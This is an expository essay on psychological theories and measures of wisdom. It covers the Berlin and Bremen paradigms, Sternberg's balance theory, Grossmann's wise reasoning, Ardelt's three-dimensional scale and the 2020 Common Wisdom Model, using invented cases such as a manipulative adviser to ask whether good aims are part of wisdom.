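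In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) call the subject of this expertise the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning knowledge and judgment about the human condition and about how to plan, manage and understand a good life. It covers how people change with age, what they owe one another, how their goals depend on their culture, and how little anyone can know in advance.

Unlike expertise in chess, wisdom cannot be scored by results. A chess player who keeps losing is not an expert, however much they know. Advice about whether to marry cannot be judged this way, because a marriage may fail through bad luck and nobody can find out how the alternative would have gone. The Berlin group therefore described an ideal answer and trained raters to judge how close each real answer comes to it. Baltes and Staudinger report that many people reach close agreement after some training, which makes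 the scores reliable but not necessarily valid.

### The procedure

Participants first practice thinking aloud, saying everything that goes through their minds. They multiply 24 by 36, name 20 animals and count the turns they took on the way to the interview. They then plan a special dinner for eight people and a move to another city, which gets them used to problems without a correct answer.

Next, the interviewer hands them a card about a fictitious person. One card describes Joyce, a 60-year-old widow who has just opened her own business when she hears that her son now has two small children to care for. She could give up the business and live with him, or help him pay for child care. Participants say what Joyce should do and consider, and what else they would need to know. They may ask as many questions as they like, but the interviewer doesn't answer them and speaks only if a participant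 is silent for more than ten seconds. Other problems concern a friend who threatens suicide, someone with a year to live, and people who realize they have not achieved what they planned.

The researchers transcribe the answers, and trained raters score each transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria. The first two apply to any expertise, and the Berlin group considers the other three specific to wisdom:

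1. Factual knowledge is broad and detailed knowledge of human nature, relationships and the usual course of a life.
2. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to weigh goals, make decisions, handle conflicts and give advice, including when to offer it.
3. Life-span contextualism is awareness of how a problem depends on a person's age, culture, historical period and personal history.
4. Value relativism is recognizing that people's values differ and being able to step back from one's own.
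5. Recognition and management of uncertainty is awareness that nobody has all the facts or can foresee the future, combined with sensible ways of acting anyway.

Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each. An answer that shows a lot of knowledge about life but considers only one set of values would therefore not qualify.

### Two answers about an early marriage

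In one of the problems, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants say what she and others should consider and do. An invented answer that would score low is:

> Fifteen? She's a child. Her parents should forbid it, and that's the end of it. She'll have forgotten him by Christmas.

An invented answer that would score high is:

> I'd find out why it has to be now. She might be pregnant, or trying to get away from something at home, and she'd need different help in each case. People who marry that young often leave school and regret it, so I'd hope she waits. But I'd hear her out first, because if I start by forbidding it she may stop talking to me. I'd ask how she pictures her life at twenty-five. If the women in her family all married young, marriage may mean something to her that it doesn't to me. I'd take that seriously, though I'd want to be sure nobody is pushing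 her. I may have misread the situation, so I'd suggest a step she can undo, like a long engagement, and talk again in a few months.

Raters might score them like this:

| Criterion | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 2: knows that teenage romances often fade | 5: mentions several motives and risks, but none in depth |
| Procedural knowledge | 1: offers only a ban | 6: listens first, asks about her goals, proposes a compromise |
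| Life-span contextualism | 1: considers nothing but her age | 6: considers her home, her family's customs and her later life |
| Value relativism | 1: ignores what marriage means to her | 6: takes her values seriously without simply adopting them |
| Uncertainty | 1: predicts the outcome with confidence | 6: admits possible error and prefers a reversible step |

The second answer averages 5.8, but it would narrowly miss the label "wise" because of the 5 for factual knowledge.

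Both speakers think the girl should wait, but their scores differ because they mention different considerations. The high-scoring answer that Baltes and Staudinger print as an example also leaves open whether the girl should marry. It raises the possibilities that she is terminally ill, has just lost her parents or lives in another culture, and ends by considering how to talk with her. This way of scoring makes sense if the problem has no single right answer, but it favors people who put their reasons into words. A grandmother who has watched three such marriages fail might have excellent reasons for saying "no" at once and still get a 1. The Berlin group was aware that length could matter, and in their manual they instruct researchers to count the words in each answer so they can compare its length with its quality.

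Value relativism is the most debatable criterion. A campaigner who believes that no custom can justify child marriage would probably lose points for that belief, though many people would consider such firmness wise. Baltes and Staudinger say they do not mean complete relativism and that wisdom includes recognizing certain universal values, but raters still have to decide which values those are.

### Do the scores identify wise people?

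The scores are fairly consistent. When adults retook the test a year later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at .65 to .94. The five criteria correlate with one another at about .50 to .77. In an Austrian study, *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013), two students rated each criterion. Raters agreed well on procedural knowledge (.72) but less well on uncertainty (.53) and contextualism (.47). The total across all ten ratings was more reliable, at .85. Using different raters for each criterion prevents one person's overall impression from affecting all five scores, though a long, fluent answer could still impress every rater.

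#### Clinical psychologists

If wisdom is an expertise, people who deal with life problems professionally should have more of it. Clinical psychologists did score higher than people of similar age and education in other fields. In two studies, however, they averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint and far from expert level.

People with a talent for such problems may also be more likely to become psychologists. *What predicts wisdom-related performance?* (Staudinger, Maciel and colleagues, 1998) examined this by comparing 36 female clinical psychologists with 54 highly educated women in other professions. The women responded to two problems and took tests of intelligence and personality. According to Baltes and Staudinger, profession on its own accounted for 15% of the variation in wisdom scores, more than any other predictor. The training may well have helped, but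 the women who chose it may have differed in ways the tests missed, such as a long-standing interest in other people's troubles.

#### People with a reputation for wisdom

Clinical psychologists may have done well only because they think like the psychologists who wrote the criteria. In *People nominated as wise*, Baltes, Staudinger and colleagues (1995) therefore tested people whom others considered wise. A panel of nonpsychologists who did not use the Berlin definition chose 21 people, none of them psychologists, from 156 public figures. These nominees, aged 41 to 79, did at least as well as clinical psychologists of similar age and scored highest of all the groups on the problem about a suicidal friend.

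This makes it unlikely that the test merely measures professional training. But distinguished public figures are probably good speakers, and a panel may know little about how they treat their families.

Glück and colleagues looked for less famous people by asking newspaper readers and radio listeners in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate someone wise. The 47 nominees who took part averaged 3.17, compared with 2.62 for 47 other people of similar age and gender, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But the nominees also had larger vocabularies and were much more likely to have a university degree (38% against 9%). After the researchers controlled for vocabulary and education, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A weak result was to be expected, because the study used only one problem and some nominators hardly knew the person they proposed, but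 the study still provides only modest evidence that the test picks out people whom others consider wise.

#### Discussion with another person

Staudinger and Baltes also tested whether people give wiser answers after consulting someone. Some participants talked the problem over with a person close to them, then thought about it and answered alone. Others imagined such a conversation with someone of their choice. Both groups scored almost one standard deviation higher than people who did neither. Older adults gained more from the real conversation than younger ones did.

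Taking advice raises the scores, which is encouraging because wise people take advice. But because scores can improve so much within one session, a low score may come from someone who knows a lot about life and answered too quickly. Merely trying to be wise is less effective. Glück and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling participants to give a wise answer made some of them do worse.

### Insight into one's own life

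Many people see a friend's problems more clearly than their own. Staudinger, in *The Study of Wisdom*, accordingly distinguishes general wisdom, which is insight into life in general, from personal wisdom, which is insight into one's own life. The Berlin problems measure general wisdom. To measure personal wisdom, Staudinger and Charlotte Mickler developed the Bremen paradigm, in which participants think aloud about themselves, for instance about what they are like as a friend. Its five criteria follow the Berlin ones closely:

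| Berlin criterion | Bremen criterion | What the Bremen criterion concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Self-knowledge | Knowing one's own strengths, weaknesses and goals |
| Procedural knowledge | Growth and self-regulation | Knowing how to manage one's feelings and keep developing |
| Life-span contextualism | Interrelating the self | Seeing how one's conduct depends on one's past and on other people |
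| Value relativism | Self-relativism | Viewing oneself from a distance and facing one's faults |
| Uncertainty | Tolerance of ambiguity | Coping with what one cannot know or control in one's own life |

Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Personal Wisdom* summarizes the main study, in which Mickler and Staudinger (2008) tested 83 adults aged 20 to 40 and 78 aged 60 to 80. Both groups did equally well on the first two criteria, but the older adults did worse on the other three. Lower fluid intelligence and less openness to new experience explained part of the difference. Mickler and Staudinger suggest that many older people prefer to see their lives in a favorable light, which may be good for their well-being but makes it harder to face their faults. Personal wisdom was also highest among people who reported a medium number of major life events. People with few may have had little to learn from, while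 people with many may have felt overwhelmed.

Across four studies with 533 people, Baltes and Staudinger found that average Berlin scores for general wisdom did not change between the ages of about 25 and 75. Older people were somewhat overrepresented in the top fifth, but Glück and colleagues did not find this among their own best performers.

General and personal wisdom may also benefit from different kinds of help. People improved their answers to the Berlin problems by talking with someone close to them. Staudinger considers a trained stranger more useful than a familiar person for reflecting on one's own life. She doesn't explain why in her summary, but one plausible reason is that friends and relatives have a settled view of a person and a stake in what that person concludes.

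### The skilled manipulator

Suppose everyone in a small town goes to Martin for advice. He tells a grieving neighbor to wait a year before she sells her house, and he helps a couple understand why they keep having the same quarrel. Both pieces of advice turn out well. Meanwhile, Martin is persuading his elderly aunt that her children no longer care about her, so that she will leave him her money. He also keeps his wife obedient by exploiting her fear of being alone.

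Martin would probably do very well on the Berlin problems. The knowledge that makes him a good adviser also helps him manipulate people. He knows what frightens them, when they are ready to listen, and how losses and old age make them vulnerable. He can set his own values aside to work out what matters to his aunt. He also knows he may have misjudged her, so he tries small suggestions first and makes sure he can back out.

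Martin's bad aims might eventually show in his advice. They surely do when he advises his aunt, because he stands to gain from her decision. But Joyce is fictitious, so he gains nothing by misleading her and has no reason not to give her the best advice he can. A test with fictitious people removes the temptations that would reveal how he differs from an honest adviser.

People often fail to act on what they know. Smokers, for example, can explain exactly why others should quit. Unless someone shows that raters can tell such people from those who follow their own advice, we should assume that a transcript may not reveal whether the speakers live by what they say. A follower of Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong knowingly, would object that Martin doesn't understand what a good life is, or he would live one. This is possible, and if it is true, his advice should sound hollow to a skilled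 rater.

Martin might score poorly under the Bremen paradigm if he flattered himself or avoided talking about his faults. But he could also describe himself frankly, as someone who enjoys controlling people and learned it from his father. That would show considerable self-knowledge without any wish to change. Or he could invent a kinder self and describe it well.

Martin also differs from a marriage counselor whose own three marriages have failed. The counselor may believe in her advice and try hard to follow it, whereas Martin has no intention of following his. Both could get the same score on the Berlin test as someone who gives equally good advice and lives by it.

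Martin's advice may be wise, and his neighbor was right to follow it. But most people would not call Martin himself wise, because their idea of a wise person includes fairness and concern for others. Baltes and Staudinger would presumably agree, since they describe wisdom in general as a perfect synergy of mind and character, used for the good of oneself and others. Martin therefore passes the Berlin group's test but does not meet its general description of wisdom.

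### Ardelt's objection and the Berlin reply

In 2004 the sociologist Monika Ardelt, who had developed a rival measure, argued that the Berlin paradigm assesses knowledge about wisdom rather than how wise a person is. In her view, only people can be wise, and the theoretical knowledge in a book of profound advice becomes wisdom only when a reader takes it to heart and lives differently. Glück and colleagues, citing Ardelt, note that intelligent people may answer a fictitious problem very wisely and then act much less wisely in a similar situation in their own lives.

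Baltes and Kunzmann (2004), in *The Two Faces of Wisdom*, replied that there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom. Researchers can treat it as a body of expert knowledge and judgment, as the Berlin group does, or look for it in wise people and what they produce. Even the wisest people only approximate wisdom, so studying them can't replace a theory of wisdom itself. Baltes and Kunzmann also denied that their conception amounts to "cold" cognition. They said it includes emotional, motivational and social factors among the causes, correlates and consequences of wisdom, and that their research clearly supports this.

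The first part of this reply is reasonable. One can study what doctors know or how they practice, and neither approach makes the other pointless. The Berlin group looks for wisdom in proverbs, constitutions and religious texts as well as in people, and considers individuals only "weak" carriers of it. On that view, a good answer to the problem about the girl is wise whoever gives it. Much of the dispute with Ardelt is about whether "wise" primarily describes persons or judgments.

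The second part is weaker because the score doesn't measure traits that merely correlate with wisdom. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a shooting test doesn't measure height, and a short player can pass it. Even if caring people usually give better answers to the Berlin problems, a high score doesn't show that a particular person cares.

Ardelt's objection also raises the testable question of whether people who score high live more wisely. In 2000 Baltes and Staudinger acknowledged that they had hardly any evidence on this. Apart from the study of nominees and some correlations with intelligence and personality, nothing linked the knowledge they measured to behavior. They didn't know whether high scorers manage their own lives better, or whether other people seek them out for advice.

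Glück and colleagues later provided a partial test. They asked participants about a very difficult event and a serious conflict in their own lives, and a separate panel rated how much wisdom the accounts showed. Berlin scores correlated at .20 with the ratings for the difficult event and at .22 with those for the conflict, accounting for only 4 to 5% of the variation. Using a single Berlin problem and imperfect ratings probably lowered the observed correlations. But both measures came from interviews, so eloquent people may have done well on both, which would raise the correlations. How people describe a conflict may also differ from how they behaved in it.

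### What in the scoring detects virtue

In the Berlin group's theory, wisdom joins mind and virtue, but virtue is hard to find in the five criteria. Factual knowledge includes knowing how to reconcile one's own well-being with that of others, but people can know how to do this without wanting to. Procedural knowledge includes considering whom a decision affects, which is as useful for exploiting people as for protecting them.

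Value relativism comes closest to a virtue because it involves respect for people with different values. An openly contemptuous answer would probably score lower on it, so the scoring does penalize some bad attitudes. But participants give up nothing by speaking respectfully about an imaginary girl. Raters may also mark down advice that strikes them as cruel, but they would then be relying on their own decency rather than on the criteria.

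Some results support the Berlin group's claim that high scorers tend to be good people. In 2003, Ute Kunzmann and Baltes found that people with higher scores put more emphasis on values related to others' well-being, although participants reported these values themselves. The Austrian data give less support. Berlin scores there had no correlation (−.01) with a questionnaire on empathic concern, which measures how much people say they feel for others in need. They did correlate, at .27, with how well participants said they could perceive and manage other people's emotions, a skill that people can use to manipulate others without caring about them. The study had Berlin scores for fewer than 100 people and could have missed a correlation of about .20 with empathic concern, so it does not show that caring is irrelevant. But it gives no reason to think that raters can infer concern for others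 from a good answer.

Baltes and Staudinger recognized the gap between their theory and the criteria. They had assumed that good intentions would accompany practically all five criteria, but by 2000 they were considering a sixth, on whether a person uses wisdom for others' good as well as their own. They feared that people might otherwise think their model ignored motivation, and wrote that "nothing could be further from our intentions".

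A sixth criterion would bring the scoring closer to the theory, but it would not exclude Martin. Raters would still be scoring a transcript, and he could add a sentence about everyone's well-being as easily as one about uncertainty. To find out what he cares about, researchers would have to ask his wife and his aunt's children, or give him a problem in which honest advice costs him money.

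## Wisdom as balance, as reasoning and as character

In the Berlin group's theory, wise people care about what is good for others, but the group's test cannot show whether a particular person does. Among other psychologists, Robert Sternberg made good aims part of his definition of wisdom. Igor Grossmann at first left them out so that he could study how people reason, and Monika Ardelt counted compassion among the traits of a wise person.

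### Sternberg's balance theory

Sternberg published his balance theory in 1998. The original definition, which Glück and Weststrate quote, describes wisdom as "the application of tacit knowledge as mediated by values" toward a common good. He has revised the wording since. Sternberg, Reznitskaya and Jarvin (2007), in *Teaching for wisdom*, wrote of intelligence, creativity and knowledge instead of tacit knowledge and added a balance between the short and the long term. Robert J. Sternberg's *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, a summary on his website, requires the values to be "positive ethical values". The full definition has six parts:

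1. Wise people use their intelligence, creativity, common sense and knowledge. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning know-how that people pick up from experience and seldom put into words, such as when to raise a painful subject.
2. Ethical values guide how they use these abilities.
3. Their aim is a common good.
4. They balance their own interests (such as pleasure, prestige or power), those of other people, and those of a wider community, country or environment.
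5. They weigh short-term consequences against long-term ones.
6. They choose among adapting to their circumstances, changing them, and leaving for new ones, or combine these responses.

Suppose Elena, who is 63, owns the only pharmacy in a small town. A chain offers her twice what anyone else would pay, but it plans to close the shop and send her customers to a branch forty miles away. Elena is tired and wants to retire. Her assistant, Tom, would lose his job, and many of her older customers don't drive. The sale would make Elena comfortable in the short term, but in the long term the town might lose its doctor too, because a practice is harder to run without a pharmacy nearby.

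Elena could adapt by working fewer hours, or leave by taking the money and moving away. She could also change the situation, for instance by letting Tom buy the shop in installments over ten years. That would bring her less money, but enough to retire on, and the town would keep its pharmacy. Her tacit knowledge matters here, because after twenty years she knows whether Tom could run the shop and how to suggest the sale without making him feel obliged.

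According to Sternberg, the weight each interest gets depends on how much each option contributes to the common good, so balanced interests need not have equal weight. If Elena needed the chain's money for medical treatment, selling might be wise, perhaps on condition that the chain deliver medicines to the town. The theory identifies what she should consider but includes no formula for deciding. It is also mainly a standard for the solution a person reaches, whereas the Berlin criteria are standards for the knowledge and judgment in the answer.

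In this theory, wisdom differs from practical intelligence because it must serve the common good. Suppose Elena cared only about money and was glad of it. If she got the best possible price, she would be rational in the thin sense. She would also pass Stanovich's test of rational integration, since she approves of her desires. But she would be unwise by Sternberg's definition, because it limits which aims a wise person can have, not just how they fit together.

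#### Whose common good?

One objection to defining wisdom in terms of the common good is that people disagree about what the common good is, so the definition seems to build in somebody's politics. Elena's customers want a pharmacy, while the chain might argue that one large branch serves more people at lower prices. A nationalist and someone who gives equal weight to foreigners would also disagree about whose good is "common".

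Sternberg concedes that "common good" has no "consensually accepted definition", but he replies that a large part of wisdom lies in finding a truly common good and persuading others that it is one. This is a reasonable defense of his definition of wisdom. Doctors can define medicine as the pursuit of health even though they disagree in some cases about what counts as health.

The reply is less helpful for measurement. Raters have to decide whether an answer serves a truly common good, and raters with similar politics could agree closely while scoring only how well each answer matches their own views. Persuading others that an answer serves the common good doesn't show that it does, because a would-be dictator may persuade millions that his rule is for their good.

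### Why clever people are foolish

Sternberg treats foolishness as the opposite of wisdom, not of intelligence. He lists six errors that foolish citizens and leaders tend to make, all of which Elena could commit without any lack of intelligence:

| Fallacy | What the person assumes | How Elena might commit it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic optimism | It will all work out | She takes for granted that another pharmacy will open |
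| Egocentrism | My interests are what matters | She compares the offers only by price |
| False omniscience | I already know enough | She never asks how many customers can drive |
| False omnipotence | I can do whatever I want | She expects to control the chain after the sale |
| False invulnerability | Nothing can happen to me | She hides the plan from Tom, sure that he won't find out |
| Ethical disengagement | Ethics are for other people | She would condemn a doctor who abandoned the town |

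Sternberg and Glück's book *Wisdom* also discusses the sunk-cost fallacy, the belief that ignorance is bliss, and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Cleverness plausibly offers little protection against such errors and may even encourage some. People who have usually been right have less reason to ask for advice, and those who have talked their way out of trouble before may expect to do it again.

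Foolishness in this sense only partly overlaps with dysrationalia. Optimism, omniscience, omnipotence and invulnerability involve false beliefs, which Stanovich would count as failures of epistemic rationality. Egocentrism and ethical disengagement can occur without them. A swindler who judges the risks accurately, never gets caught and enjoys the money is rational in the thin sense, but Sternberg would still call him foolish.

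The evidence for the theory consists largely of examples. In *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, Grossmann and Brienza (2018) apply the theory to Martin Winterkorn, who led Volkswagen when its diesel fraud came to light. They suggest that he committed the fallacies of false omnipotence and ethical disengagement, though he denied any wrongdoing or knowledge of it. They took the case from *Fortune* magazine's 2016 list of disappointing leaders. Fallacies are easy to find in people who have already failed, and observers might have called the same confidence "vision" if the company had prospered. A fair test would rate leaders before anyone knew how their decisions turned out.

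Sternberg also claims that leaders who fail more often lack wisdom than analytical intelligence. This may be true, but range restriction could explain it. If organizations select leaders partly for intelligence, few leaders will have too little of it, so most failures will have some other cause. In that case, the pattern would not show that wisdom matters more than intelligence for leadership in general.

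### Grossmann's wise reasoning

Grossmann and Brienza define wisdom more narrowly, as a way of reasoning about problems in which the facts are incomplete and people's interests conflict. It has four main features:

- Intellectual humility is recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge.
- Perspective taking is considering how the situation looks to the other people involved.
- Expecting change means recognizing that the situation may develop in more than one way.
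- Seeking compromise means trying to reconcile the different viewpoints and interests.

They illustrate these with a letter to the advice columnist Abigail Van Buren. A woman complains that her husband shows political news clips to visiting friends, who are too polite to object, and that he refuses to stop. Someone who reasons wisely might begin by admitting they don't know why he does it. They would consider that he may stop after the election, think about how the friends feel, and look for an arrangement that suits everyone. An intelligent but self-focused person might instead collect examples of his bad behavior to prove him wrong, which could damage the marriage.

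The contrast is less clear than it looks, because Grossmann and Brienza acknowledge that an intelligent person could also take the first approach. In their example, the harm seems to come from self-focus rather than intelligence. However, the letter illustrates that intelligence is equally useful for winning the argument and for understanding the husband, so it does not determine which one a person will try to do.

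#### Measuring wise reasoning

Researchers measure wise reasoning in two main ways. In the Wise Reasoning Paradigm, people read short descriptions of personal or political conflicts and say or write how the situation might develop and why. Trained raters score the answers for features such as those above. Like the Berlin test, this is a performance measure, but it asks for a forecast rather than advice.

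The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale is a self-report measure. People recall a recent conflict of their own and answer 21 questions about how they thought at the time, for example whether they "double-checked whether the other person's opinions might be correct". The questions cover the four features and whether people viewed the conflict as an outsider would.

The features go together more closely on the questionnaire than when raters score people's answers. In figures that Glück and Weststrate compile, recognizing the limits of one's knowledge correlated at only .03 to .43 with the other features when raters did the scoring. On the questionnaire, humility, perspective taking and expecting change all had loadings of roughly .72 to .85 on a common factor. (When there is only one factor, a loading is the correlation between a measure and that factor.) The difference may arise because wise reasoning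 is more unified in real conflicts than in answers to invented ones, or because people who remember behaving well in a conflict rate themselves highly on everything.

Questions about a particular event are probably easier to answer accurately than questions about one's general character. In a more recent review, *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate count such situated measures as an advance over general self-reports. But people can still remember a particular event in a self-serving way. After a quarrel, a husband and wife may each sincerely report having tried hard to see the other's side, even if one of them didn't.

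One advantage of the situated approach is that researchers can use it repeatedly with the same person. Grossmann and Brienza report that wise reasoning varies at least as much within one person over several days as between people's averages. A single score may therefore reflect the day as much as the person. They don't rule out that wisdom is a trait, because people still differ in their averages and in how they respond to particular situations.

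#### Other people's problems and one's own

Grossmann and Ethan Kross gave the name "Solomon's paradox" to people's tendency to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. The name refers to King Solomon, who was famous for his judgments about other people's disputes but foolish in his private life. In experiments Grossmann and Kross published in 2014, people who imagined that their own partner had cheated on them reasoned less wisely than people who imagined the same thing happening to someone else.

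This difference might be partly justified, because people know much more about their own partners than about a friend's and so have less reason to say that they lack information. But that doesn't fully explain the difference. Grossmann and Kross found that it disappeared, among both younger and older adults, when people took a more distant view of their own problem, even though this gave them no new knowledge. Other experimenters have created this distance by asking people to think about themselves in the third person. In another study that Glück and Weststrate describe, Americans reasoned more wisely about US politics when they imagined the perspective of someone in Iceland.

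People therefore seem able to reason more wisely than they often do when they are personally involved. Stanovich similarly distinguishes between being able to check an answer and being disposed to do so. The finding also fits Ardelt's objection to the Berlin test, since people who advise a fictitious person wisely may not live wisely themselves.

Wanting to be good may help people reason wisely. *The Wisdom in Virtue* (Huynh, Oakes and colleagues, 2017) found that people who cared more about pursuing virtue reasoned more wisely about personal conflicts. It also reported in two studies that the strength of this relation depended on whose conflict it was. A later correction said that this second result had been analyzed incorrectly in the second study, and even in the original analysis the effect accounted for only about 1% of the variance. This result is at most weak evidence that good aims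 make people apply their wisdom to themselves.

### Ardelt's wise person

Ardelt considers wisdom a combination of three personality dimensions. The cognitive dimension is the desire to know the truth and understand the deeper meaning of events, especially those that concern oneself and other people. The Berlin test, by contrast, emphasizes how much a person knows. The reflective dimension is the willingness to look at things from different perspectives, which gradually makes people less self-centered and less likely to blame others for their own troubles. The compassionate dimension, which Ardelt originally called affective, is sympathetic love for others.

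Her Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale measures them with 39 questions. People who agree that "ignorance is bliss" lose points on the cognitive dimension. Those who say that things often go wrong for them through no fault of their own lose points on the reflective one. Agreeing with "sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone" raises the compassionate score.

The dimensions are related, but not closely. Glück and Weststrate report that the cognitive dimension correlated at .41 with the reflective dimension and at .30 with the compassionate one. An average of all three can therefore hide a serious weakness in one. A curious, self-critical person who cares little about others could score higher overall than a kind person with little interest in deep questions, although Ardelt's definition requires all three qualities.

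More compassion is also not always wiser. In a study that Glück and Weststrate cite, people who watched videos of others giving advice considered those who showed moderate empathy the wisest. Someone who fully shares a friend's anger at his wife, for instance, may find it hard to imagine her side of the story.

#### The self-reflection paradox

Questionnaires pose a special problem for measuring wisdom because wiser people can rate themselves lower. Suppose Ruth and Keith both read the statement "I always try to look at all sides of a problem." Ruth remembers two occasions last month when she didn't and gives herself 3 out of 5. Keith can't remember any, because he seldom examines his own behavior, and gives himself a 5. Ruth scores lower because of the self-knowledge that makes her wiser than Keith, which Glück and Weststrate call the self-reflection paradox.

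Glück and Weststrate list correlations of .23 to .30 between three self-report scales and the Berlin test, a performance measure. The paradox may weaken this relation, but it is not strong enough to give the wisest people the lowest questionnaire scores, which would make the correlations negative.

Other weaknesses of self-reports could lower the correlation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) mentions that people may give answers that make them look good. Questionnaires also ask about typical behavior, while wisdom matters most in rare and difficult situations. Most people are usually patient with their relatives, but that doesn't show how they will behave when the family argues over an inheritance.

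### Are good ends part of wisdom?

Martin, the invented adviser who helps his neighbors and manipulates his aunt and his wife, makes the differences between these definitions clear:

| Account of wisdom | Must a wise person have good ends? | How Martin would do |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin test | In theory yes, but the scoring barely checks | Probably very well |
| Balance theory | Yes, by definition | Unwise, because he serves only himself |
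| Wise reasoning, narrowly defined | No | Probably well, since he understands others and knows he may be wrong |
| Ardelt's three dimensions | Yes, compassion is one of them | Unwise, though he could lie on the questionnaire |

Grossmann and Brienza left ends out of their definition of wisdom because they wanted to compare wisdom with intelligence, and the comparison is clearer if both are kinds of thinking. They warn that their findings do not apply to wisdom in its wider sense. The narrow definition also lets researchers investigate whether wise reasoners tend to be good people, which would be true by definition if wisdom included goodness.

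The broad definition fits ordinary usage better. Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, suggests deciding whether a quality is part of wisdom by asking whether someone can be wise without it, whether someone can have it without being wise, and whether increasing it would increase wisdom. She answers that people cannot be wise without good moral aims, that they can have such aims without being wise, and that strengthening those aims would probably increase wisdom. She does not consider gratitude part of wisdom, because many grateful people are unwise and making them more grateful would hardly make them wiser.

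Experts do not all share these intuitions. Grossmann (2021), in *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey*, asked 135 scholars, mostly psychologists and philosophers, how morality and wisdom are related. Almost half considered morality necessary for wisdom, and about a quarter considered it a precursor. About a sixth thought that being wise is enough to make a person moral. The survey was in English and did not use a representative sample, so the exact percentages mean little, but the experts clearly had no consensus.

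The scholars' comments suggest that they understood the question in two ways. Those who considered morality necessary tended to describe it as part of wisdom, while the others were more likely to say that wisdom helps people act morally. Researchers could test the second claim because it is about cause and effect, but no experiment could refute the first, which is about what the word "wisdom" means.

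Of the 92 people who answered a question about moral intentions and actions, more than half said that wisdom depends on moral intentions, and somewhat fewer than half said that it depends on moral actions. The marriage counselor who tries and fails to follow her own advice has good intentions, so she could be wise by the first standard but perhaps not by the second, while Martin meets neither.

### The common model of 2020

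In 2020 Grossmann, Ardelt, Weststrate and other researchers proposed the Common Wisdom Model to try to end the disagreement. They reviewed existing theories and surveyed researchers to find what most researchers agreed on. The model's short definition of wisdom is the "morally-grounded application of meta-cognition to reasoning ..." (quoted in Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021, *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*). Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.

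According to a summary by the University of Waterloo, where Grossmann works, the model has a reasoning part and a moral part. The reasoning part consists of being humble about one's knowledge, adapting to the context, considering several viewpoints and trying to balance them. The moral part consists of considering people's shared humanity, focusing on the common good and pursuing the truth. Grossmann had thus added moral aims to skills much like those he had earlier studied on their own.

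A person can hold one of the moral aims without another. Some brilliant researchers, for example, have been devoted to the truth but indifferent to other people. If pursuing the truth counts as a moral aim, two scholars can agree that wisdom is "morally grounded" even if only one of them thinks wise people must care about others.

#### Objections

The journal that published the model also printed nine critical commentaries. Kristjánsson and colleagues say the two main complaints are that the model neglects emotion and is vague about morality. They quote Grossmann's admission that the moral part is "underspecified".

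*A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020) argues that the model doesn't explain how its two parts are related. If they are independent, some people will have good intentions but reason badly, and others will reason well but have low morals and become skilled manipulators like Martin. Yet some descriptions of the model imply that one part depends on the other. In some passages, moral aims motivate people to reason wisely. In others, wise reasoning has to come first because it allows people to act on their moral aims and override their self-interest.

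Whether reasoning produces moral aims matters to anyone who wants to make people wiser. If it does, teaching people to consider other perspectives should also make them better people, but if the two are independent, it might only make them better at manipulating others. Lees and Young cite an experiment in which encouraging this kind of reasoning made people more cooperative. That is some evidence for a connection, but it doesn't show that people's aims changed, because they can also cooperate out of self-interest.

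Lees and Young also criticize the model for leaving out theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. They discuss one of the model's examples, in which someone must catch a train to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding and can get a ticket only by stealing it from a distracted, wealthy-looking stranger. An unwise person applies the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one also considers that failing to deliver the rings may be disloyal. Lees and Young object that weighing loyalty against honesty does not yet count as thinking about one's own thinking, and that people usually recognize what loyalty requires by imagining how their friends would feel.

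They are probably right that wise people need this ability, but requiring it would not exclude Martin, who understands very well what his aunt thinks and feels. The example also shows that the model barely specifies which moral aims should take priority. A person who wants to steal the ticket could use loyalty as an excuse and feel wiser for having considered both sides.

Kristjánsson and colleagues would rather return to Aristotle, who distinguished practical wisdom (*phronesis*) from mere cleverness (*deinotes*). Cleverness can serve any goal, whereas practical wisdom has moral aims and guides decisions when virtues such as honesty and loyalty conflict. They argue that their model explains better than the common model why wise people act on their judgments, because it includes moral emotions. This would address both complaints, but so far the argument is largely theoretical, and they have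 a stake in it because they developed the model.

Glück agrees with the common model that wisdom requires moral aims, but objects that it also requires managing one's emotions. She writes that after more than twenty years of research, she could probably answer a difficult life problem in a way that raters would score as wise, yet she sometimes yells, slams doors and curses, or at least would like to. An earlier survey of 30 experts supports her. On average, they rated the importance of empathy to wisdom at 8.3 out of 9 and that of emotional regulation at 8.0.

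Glück suspects that these qualities are missing because the model includes only what nearly all researchers agreed on. She also doubts that the field needs one shared model. When she began her research in 1999, the Berlin model dominated, and she thinks the field became richer once that model had competitors. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) took the opposite view in their reply to the commentaries, *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom*. They also tried to clarify what morality means for wisdom and how it relates to reasoning.

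### Glück and Weststrate's integrative model

Two years later, Glück and Weststrate proposed a model that brings emotion and character back in. It is a model of wise behavior in difficult situations, and it works in three steps:

1. A difficult problem puts a person in a certain state of mind. People who are curious and open-minded, concerned for others and good at regulating emotions are more likely to stay open, caring and calm.
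2. That state determines how well they can use what they know about life and themselves, their awareness of uncertainty and other perspectives, and their ability to examine their own thinking.
3. If they can use these abilities fully, they are likely to reason and act wisely.

Imagine Elena's neighbors accuse her of betraying the town. She still knows as much about the pharmacy as she did that morning, but if she gets angry, she may stop listening and sign the contract out of spite. She can use what she knows if she stays calm and still cares what happens to her neighbors. This is how the model explains why people are wiser on some days than others, and wiser about a friend's marriage than their own.

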